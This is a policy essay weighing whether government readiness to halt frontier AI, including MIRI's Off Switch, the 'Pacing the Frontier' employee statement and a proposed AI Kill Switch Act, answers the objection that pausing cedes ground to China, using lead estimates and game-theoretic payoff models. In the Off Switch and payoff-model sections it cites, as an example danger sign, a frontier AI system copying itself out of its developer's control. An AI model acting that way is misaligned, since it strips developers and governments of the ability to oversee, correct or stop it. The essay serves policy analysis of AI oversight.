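# Whether readiness to halt AI answers the national security case against pausing in the US–China race

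## What it means to be ready to halt AI, and who has to be persuaded

Halt readiness is a proposal for governments to build the means to stop frontier AI development before anyone has decided to stop it, and to use those means only if rival countries stop too. Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. That work takes enormous amounts of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), and most of it happens in the United States and China. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

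Many people who worry about where AI is heading have asked for a pause. The usual reply in Washington is that slowing American work would give China a strategic advantage, possibly a permanent one. This is the ceding-ground objection. Sedensky reported in September 2026 that President Donald Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down on the grounds that doing so would help China catch up. Halt readiness is a smaller request than a pause, and its advocates think that people who reject a pause could still accept it.

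### Pause, halt, readiness and kill switch

A unilateral pause binds one country's developers while developers in rival countries continue. The United States came close to one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic. The suspension was total and lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Like a unilateral pause, the controls bound an American company and no Chinese one, although they restricted access to finished models rather than the training of new ones.

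A mutual halt would bind the United States and China at the same time, with some way to check that both comply. Nobody has tried one for AI. In a simple case, both governments would order their companies to stop training more powerful models from the same date, and inspectors would visit the large data centres to confirm it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, cites two precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. It concedes that neither fits well. Past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be very useful, economically and militarily, before the point where MIRI thinks progress has to stop.

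Halt readiness means having the technical, legal and diplomatic tools for a mutual halt in place before anyone decides to use them. One such tool would be a register of where the AI chips are. Completing it would not halt anything, but a government without one could sign a halt and not know which buildings it applied to. Readiness also requires an agreed trigger, meaning the event or measured capability that would bring the halt into force, and a way for each side to verify that the other is complying.

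A "kill switch" for a single AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) is different from readiness to halt AI, though the terms are easy to confuse. MuleSoft, a software firm owned by Salesforce, has a product with that name. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps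 Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill would cover developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

A government could hold all of these powers and still be unable to halt frontier AI. A kill switch stops a particular system that has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop the same company, or a Chinese one, from training a stronger system in the meantime.

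### MIRI's Off Switch

MIRI calls halt readiness the "Off Switch". Its Technical Governance Team defined it in May 2025, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. Governments would build it well before they needed it. The team did not specify who would operate it, but suggested the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The team expected the switch to have levels, so that an authority could choose how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers.

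In this scheme, a halt could go through three stages. The first is acute risk mitigation, or dealing with an emergency such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. This stage includes measures such as kill switches, which the team considers insufficient on their own. The second is a short-term pause of months to years to buy time, and the third is a long-term moratorium that might last decades.

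The team asked only for the switch because it saw too little consensus or political will for an actual halt in 2025. Its main request was that humanity keep the option open. It argued that building the switch does not commit anyone to using it or require agreement about how dangerous AI is. The same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which security officials already worry about.

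Such an official might balk for two reasons. First, MIRI wants the capacity to halt AI because it believes an eventual halt is the best way to avoid losing control of AI, so anyone who suspects that readiness is a step towards a pause can find support in the founding document. Second, a switch need not be international. The paper includes a research question about whether a minimal version could operate only inside the United States, and the team also considered an American pause that comes first, with the US using its lead over China to negotiate a wider one. A domestic switch could be used for a unilateral pause. Since the equipment would work whatever China did, any condition about China would have to come from a law or treaty on when to use it. By April 2026 MIRI was leaning towards the joint version, and its *Summary* of the paper describes an international pause as "likely both safer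 and more politically viable" than a domestic one.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the Canadian House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics on 26 November 2025, "Building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development" (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). He wanted the ability to impose fairly strenuous restrictions on the most powerful general systems if the political will to do so existed. He said it did not exist yet. Self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery could stay, he said.

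Bourgon also granted something close to the premise of the objection that pausing cedes ground. He said that if one actor decides the risk is too great and slows down, that does little to prevent anyone else from building the dangerous system. Security officials start from the same observation, but they fear losing a race, while Bourgon fears that someone else would cause the catastrophe anyway.

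### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

For about a year, the request came mainly from people outside the AI companies. Then, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

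"Pacing", as the word came to be used in 2026, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, whether or not development stops completely. "Automated AI development" means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. The text does not mention China by name.

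Several of the signatories run the research they were asking for help in slowing. Among them were:

- from Anthropic, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah
- from OpenAI, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen
- from Meta, the chief scientist of its AI division, Shengjia Zhao
- from Google and its laboratory DeepMind, the safety head Anca Dragan and the chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon
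- from the start-up Thinking Machines, the chief scientist John Schulman.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

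The list opened with 1,134 names, the figure in the headline of Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). A copy made that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026) shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Two days later the count had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. Most of these signatories were therefore on the list when it opened, and another 190 joined in the first week.

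The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement does not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one, with a third party to support them when the time came. The personal comments under the statement vary more than his account suggests. Schulman signed to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The signatories agreed on the tools, but some already wanted to use them. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

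The request is modest compared with MIRI's Off Switch. It centres on automated AI research and includes nothing about a moratorium or who would decide. Under both proposals, governments would build the means to halt AI first and argue about using them afterwards.

### Who counts as a security official

The employees addressed their request to "the U.S. government", which on this subject is several bodies with different powers:

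- The White House comes first, meaning the president and the National Security Council, the staff who coordinate foreign and defence policy for him.
- The Treasury speaks for the United States in the AI talks with China. Before the first official round under Trump, planned for September 2026, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation. He was still presenting the dialogue in November, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
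- The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, buys and uses military AI, and would have to plan around any limit on it.
- The intelligence agencies would do much of the work of judging whether China was keeping its side of a halt.
- The Commerce Department houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, counts both among the administration's most important levers on AI.
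- In Congress, the committees on the armed services, intelligence, foreign affairs and homeland security matter most. A lasting legal power to halt AI would probably need a statute, and a formal treaty would need two thirds of the Senate. As of July 2026 lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

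These bodies need not agree, and in November 2026 some of them were fighting publicly over how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing an administration "openly divided" as the president left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had resisted tighter restrictions because he thought they would start a trade war. Bessent wanted them, and complained that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce eventually published a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, with an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its writing.

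The dispute was over chip controls, but a halt would involve the same departments. The two sides don't divide neatly into hawks and doves. The Treasury's negotiator with Beijing on AI risk pressed for tougher controls, while the Commerce Department, which administers them, was reluctant to use them. An advocate of a halt would need to persuade both departments, because Treasury handles the negotiations and Commerce writes the controls. Trump could settle such disputes, but when reporters asked him about this one, he said that neither view was wrong or right and that he would make a decision.

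## Why US security officials reject a pause that binds only America

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance gave a plain version of the objection that a US-only pause would cede ground to China. New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if America paused and China did not.

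For a unilateral pause to be the mistake that Vance feared, four things need to be true:

1. Leading in AI brings large, perhaps decisive, military and economic power.
2. China would carry on while America stopped.
3. The US lead is short enough for a pause to use it up.
4. America could not win back a lead it had lost.

The objection can hold even if each of these is somewhat doubtful. An official who thinks the stakes are high enough may refuse a pause because of even a modest chance of permanent loss.

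### What a lead in AI is worth

*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that both governments see the AI race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. Cyber operations are probably the clearest example of the advantage a lead of some months gives. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and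 Kimi K3 in none.

The simulated network had no defenders, so both countries' models would do worse against a guarded one. An intelligence agency would still care a great deal about whether its country's models were ahead or behind.

It is more doubtful that such advantages add up to decisive power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival in one strike could never rehearse it under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect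 its systems from networks or deliver its weapons by other means. A perfect defence against nuclear attack would face similar obstacles. So a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

If Fearon is right, losing the lead would deprive America of influence, markets and some conventional and cyber advantage, but it would not leave the country open to conquest. That is a smaller loss than "enslaved" implies, though few security officials would call it acceptable. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike might attack first, even if that belief was wrong.

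The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives when each side has to guess what the other can do. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, and on her view a pause might prolong that dangerous period. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as the systems improve.

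### Whether China would keep going

A unilateral American pause gives Beijing no reason to stop. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China, so Chinese progress does not depend on one firm's choices. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a paper from the campaign group ControlAI, that at least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, openly says it is trying to build superintelligence.

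It is harder to say how fast China would go, because some of its progress comes from America. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the AI capability China gets from domestic chips, talent and data from the capability it derives from the US. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, training environments bought from American suppliers, help from American models, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and looks relatively fixable.

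There is some evidence that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, has contributed to China's progress. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), although analysts cited there also credit more efficient methods. In late November, *Reuters* (BFM.ru, 2026), a Russian account of a Reuters report, said that Chinese models were slowing because of American chip restrictions and because OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting distillation harder.

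During an American pause, Chinese labs could keep distilling existing models, but they would run out of stronger models to copy as they caught up. China would therefore keep advancing, though probably more slowly, and nobody has a good measurement of how much it would slow down.

### How long the American lead is

Most recent estimates put America's lead over China at six to nine months. Some of the most careful come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gives Chinese and American models the same tasks, then uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. It then compares a Chinese model's release date with that of an American model with a similar score.

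CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this to a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the US lead six months. On cyber tasks, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which makes the lead four months. In May, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind.

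Using its own index of model capability, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023. Less formal estimates appear in Tuquero's (2026) PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, and in Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

| Who made the estimate | Date | Basis | US lead |
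|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, in Tuquero | June 2025 | Own judgement | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Capability index, models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, in Tuquero | January 2026 | Time for a Chinese firm to match the best new US model | 6–18 months |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
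| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Benchmarks, matched by release date | About 6 months (4 in cyber) |
| Western experts, in Volz and Metz | September 2026 | General estimate | Around 6 months |
| Wang | November 2026 | Own judgement | 6–9 months |

Other estimates of the US lead are much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October, and Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap in April, citing Stanford's AI Index.

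These percentages compare test scores and don't convert into months. When a test is easy for the best models, they all score near the top, so the gap is small whatever the real difference is. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5%. On a private test, in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Developers can also train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily train for one they have never seen.

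A single release can also shift opinion sharply. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how this shook policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. The cyber tests a week later gave less dramatic results. By 27 November the worry had reversed, with Ahmed (2026) reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

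America's lead in chips is larger and looks more durable. Wang estimates that America has roughly seven times as much compute as China and that the gap is still widening. Wang also thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American ones. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

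A pause in training would leave those chips where they are. Washington's export policy could do more damage to America's advantage in compute. In January 2026 the administration let Nvidia sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to China with restrictions. Tuquero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that unrestricted exports of such chips would sharply reduce America's advantage.

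### What a six-month pause would do

Suppose America stops improving its frontier models for six months and China does not. A lead of six months means that Chinese labs have now roughly what American labs had six months ago. How much of it survives depends on the pace at which Chinese labs keep moving:

lead after the pause = lead before − (Chinese pace × length of the pause)

A pace of 1 means that Chinese labs make as much progress each month as American labs used to. This is a reasonable starting point because the gap between them has stayed in the same broad range since 2023. A pace of 0.5, used only as an illustration, means that Chinese progress slows by half once there are no newer American models to learn from.

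| Chinese pace during the pause | Starting lead of 6 months | Starting lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lead left | 12 months left |
| 0.5 | 3 months left | 15 months left |

With a lead of eighteen months, America would still be ahead after the pause under either assumption. With a lead of six months, it could end up level with China. If the lead were only three months, Sacks's lowest figure, a China moving at full pace would end up three months ahead.

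The evidence fits a short US lead much better. Sheehan's highest estimate is eighteen months, and the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is fourteen months. So the officials have a good case on this point, at least against a pause of six months or more.

Officials have a harder time reconciling their objection to a one-sided pause with President Trump's account of the race. "We're leading China by a lot," Trump said in Davos in January 2026, and he had said much the same twice in the preceding days. If he were right, the United States could pause for six months without losing its lead. The objection depends on the lead being short, which is closer to what Sacks said.

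The arithmetic leaves out two factors, one that makes a pause less harmful to America and one that makes it more harmful. America would come out of the pause with far more compute than China, and could have kept building data centres throughout, so it would have better prospects even if Chinese models had caught up. The formula also counts every month equally, but if AI systems take over much of AI research, one month could bring as much progress as several do today, and a pause at that point would set America back further than the table suggests.

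### Whether America could catch up again

The fear of a permanent loss rests mostly on automated AI R&D. A country whose AI systems were building better AI systems might pull further ahead every month, and a rival that started slightly behind might never catch up. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought their companies could be close to automating AI R&D. If they are right, the timing of a pause matters more than its length. But this forecast of a permanent lead could be wrong if, for example, research runs short of chips or the follower can copy the leader's results.

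The record so far gives some reason to think America could catch up if it fell behind. China has stayed within about a year of the frontier with a fraction of America's compute. America would have several times China's compute, more revenue and a large share of the world's best researchers. Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. American companies could therefore study a leading Chinese model directly, for as long as Beijing let the labs keep publishing. America has not had to attempt any of this, because it has been in the lead. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

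China's advantage is in building things. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while America has none. Wang used to think this put China in the better long-run position if it could solve its chip shortage, but he has changed his mind over the past year, largely because the shortage has got worse.

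A short pause with export controls still in force would therefore leave America with its best means of recovery. A pause of many years might not, because it would give China time to build a competitive chip industry. The claim that America could never regain a lost lead seems to me the least supported of the four, though a mistake about it would do the most harm.

### Whether there is one race

Some analysts think it is wrong to describe the US and China as being in a race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that American labs concentrate on AGI and even superintelligence, while China takes a different approach. Luong describes a strategy built on adoption, in which cheap, open models attract users, whose use helps improve the models and so attracts more users. Developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models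 by March 2026. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, also sees China aiming for models that are cheap and good enough for mass use.

On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the contest may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. In a 2025 article cited by Kreps and colleagues, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND counted five separate US–China races.

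If adoption is what counts, America would lose less by pausing frontier development than the objection implies, since companies could keep selling the models they already had. But it would still lose something. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less, and Chinese competitors like that would keep improving while American models did not. China also appears interested in the frontier, since Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence and Moonshot is topping coding rankings.

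Other critics say that nobody wins the race. The journalist Robert Wright, interviewed by Lawfare, considers the race framing self-defeating, and Brundage's warning about cut corners supports a similar conclusion. Being first is worth nothing if the winner builds something it cannot control. This directly challenges the idea that leadership brings power, but only people who take loss of control seriously will find it persuasive, and some of the officials concerned do not.

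### Which officials a mutual halt could win over

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the clearest example of an official who would oppose a pause even if it also bound China. In August 2025 he described the administration's AI Action Plan as a national effort "to remain the leader" (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). The next month he told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (quoted in Axios 2025). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

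Kratsios gave his reasons at more length in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He recalled that Vance had used the previous summit, in Paris, to move the discussion from safety to opportunity. He argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and holds back competition, and that central control in the name of safety raises the danger of tyranny. None of these arguments depends on what China does, and binding China as well would require more of the international machinery he objects to.

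Vance told Douthat he worried that China would carry on if America paused. A halt that reliably stopped China too would address that worry. Trump's reported reason for resisting a slowdown, that it would help China catch up, also does not rule out a mutual one. Sacks's position is less clear because his remarks concern the size of America's lead, and an official could use them to oppose either a unilateral pause or any pause at all.

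In Congress, Lieu and Moran accept some limits on AI, as their kill switch bill shows, but we can't tell from it whether they would support a halt to frontier development, whether or not China joined.

Some of the strongest advocates of restraint also object to acting alone. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, yet Leahy and Alfour write that unilaterally restricting AI development would weaken the United States economically and militarily. They call a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, with mutual monitoring and penalties for countries that refuse to comply.

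ControlAI makes an exception for superintelligence, which it thinks a country should ban even if others do not, because an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. ControlAI and an official like Vance could therefore agree that any restrictions on chips and today's models must also bind China. They would still have to settle whether building superintelligence first would give a country an advantage or lead it to disaster.

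## How the calculation changes when a halt would bind China too

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as answering, "I think so." According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, his support also depended on every country joining.

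Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that anyone could meet that condition. In a joint session at the same meeting, he agreed with Hassabis that slower progress would be better. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down, he replied that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". He preferred to stop selling chips to China, which would leave the contest between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. He was therefore hoping to slow China without its consent rather than through a mutual halt.

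By July, Hassabis had a more specific plan, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He wanted an American standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, and the frontier labs to coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Like halt readiness, his plan includes a trigger, but an American body would have no power over Chinese labs.

### A small model of the choice

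Suppose a danger sign has appeared, such as a frontier system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. The United States can halt or carry on racing. The scores below are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for America:

- Both countries race: R = 40
- Both countries halt: H = 60
- America halts alone: S = 10

A unilateral pause would swap 40 for 10, so on these numbers an official is right to reject it. A halt that certainly bound China would swap 40 for 60. In practice nobody could be certain, so let q be the chance that the halt really binds China. Halting is then worth qH + (1−q)S on average, and it beats racing when

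q > (R − S) / (H − S) = 30 / 50 = 0.6

The objection that a pause cedes ground to China compares a continued race with a US pause alone, and leaves out a halt by both countries. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) points out a similar gap in a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

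The required q depends heavily on how bad it would be for America to halt alone. If the result resembled the "enslaved" America that Vance imagined, S might be −100, and q would have to exceed 0.875. If America could win back a lost lead fairly easily, S might be 30, and a q of just over a third would be enough. America's advantage in chips therefore matters here too, because the more easily America could recover if China cheated, the less assurance it would need before signing.

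Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A state that could survive being cheated could wait to see what its rival did. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got somewhat ahead, while advocates said that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who disagree about a six-month AI pause often disagree about whether the United States would still be safe if China got somewhat ahead.

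### What readiness is worth in advance

Readiness works like a financial option: a government pays for it now and decides later whether to use it. Let d be the chance that a danger sign ever comes, and c the standing cost, meaning what readiness costs while no halt is in force. The value of readiness is

V = d × max(0, qH + (1−q)S − R) − c

The "max" is there because a government that would lose by halting can simply carry on racing. With d = 0.3, the formula gives:

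| Chance that the halt binds China (q) | Average value of halting | Gain over racing | Value of readiness (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 3 − c |
| 0.5 | 35 | None, so America races | −c |

At q = 0.8, readiness is worth having if it costs less than 3. At q = 0.5, America would have paid for the ability to halt but would be unwise to use it. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds nothing to V, but each further increase of 0.1 adds 1.5. A government could therefore spend a lot on verification and get no benefit until the system was fairly good.

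The formula also assumes that leaders would not use the switch when q was too low, which an official might doubt. After a frightening incident, public pressure could push a president into a halt at q = 0.5, which would lose America 5 points on average. If the chance of such an incident is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and an official who takes this risk seriously should add that loss to c. MIRI's assurance that building a switch commits nobody to using it does not remove this worry.

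The idea that a country can make itself safer by cooperating with an enemy is old in defence policy. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on it. They wanted to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, describes arms control as an extension of traditional strategy and adds that the level of armament might not fall. This is probably the precedent a security official would find easiest to accept, because it treats an agreement with a rival as part of defending the country.

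But Schelling and Halperin could assume that both superpowers feared nuclear war and that governments owned the weapons. Private companies own frontier AI models, and officials still disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk to both China and America.

### Three grounds for refusing

An official can accept all of this reasoning and still turn readiness down, because the answer depends on the values that go in.

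**Racing is at least as good as a mutual halt (R ≥ H).** In this case, no value of q is high enough. Kratsios seems to hold this view, since his doubts about the danger raise R and his fear of centralised control lowers H. A danger sign might change his mind, because R and H describe the situation after one has appeared. This is perhaps the best argument for agreeing on a trigger early, because someone who prefers racing today could accept a halt under conditions he doesn't expect to arise.

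**China probably wouldn't be bound (q is too low).** Amodei raised this doubt at Davos, and an official with Vance's worry would share it. Such people might want a mutual halt but refuse to sign one until they knew what inspectors could check and what China would lose by cheating.

**The drawbacks of readiness are too large (c is too high).** Someone might put q at 0.8 and still refuse because they put c above 3, given the secrets exposed to inspectors or the concessions made to Beijing. A low estimate of d, the chance of a danger sign, has the same effect. If d is 0.1, readiness is worth having only if c is below 1, because America would bear the ongoing drawbacks whether or not the sign ever came.

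### Whether either side would be tempted to cheat

The model so far leaves out what a country gets if it races while the other halts. We call this payoff T and assume, for simplicity, that China's payoffs mirror America's.

| Payoff from racing alone | Best choice if the other side halts | Best choice if the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| T = 70 | Race (70 against 60) | Race (40 against 10) |
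| T = 55 | Halt (60 against 55) | Race (40 against 10) |

With T = 70, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 40, although both would get 60 if they halted. With T = 55, it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each country prefers to halt if the other does, so a mutual halt is stable once each expects the other to halt. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither country wants to halt alone.

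Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would have wanted to keep going while everyone else paused. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central part of the case for racing, and rejects it partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because America and China would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence if it might start a war, escape control or upset a country's own political system.

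They are right if racing alone would still be very dangerous. A country that cheated on a nuclear treaty got a weapon it could use, but one that secretly trained an AI system it couldn't control would face a disaster, so T would be low. An official who thinks engineers would probably keep control will instead think T is high. An American and a Chinese official could disagree about which game they are playing, and each would have to guess the other's view.

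A prisoner's dilemma can still end in a halt if cheating is likely to fail. Suppose a country caught cheating loses its advantage at once, and both countries go back to racing and get 40. With T = 70, cheating then has a lower expected payoff than honouring the halt whenever the chance of being caught is above one third. Repeated dealings help too. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) emphasises the "shadow of the future", meaning the value of later cooperation that a cheater would lose. Jervis recommends breaking a big bargain into small steps, so that each side can check the other before risking much. Automated AI R&D could undermine both safeguards, because cheating successfully once might produce a lead so large that there would be no next round.

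### How bad the danger has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much two countries would have to fear losing control of superintelligence before they would pause. Each country can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but makes it less likely to win. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give:

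| Cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe win | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 times | Races even if the other pauses |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pauses if the other pauses, races if the other races |
| Above about 8.9 times | Pauses whatever the other does |

Halt readiness is aimed at people whose views fall in the middle row, while ControlAI's position on superintelligence belongs in the bottom row. Jervis describes a trap for countries that fear a mutual race more than anything else. If each would still rather race alone than have both halt, they are playing Chicken, and the country that seems more willing to race can force the other to back down.

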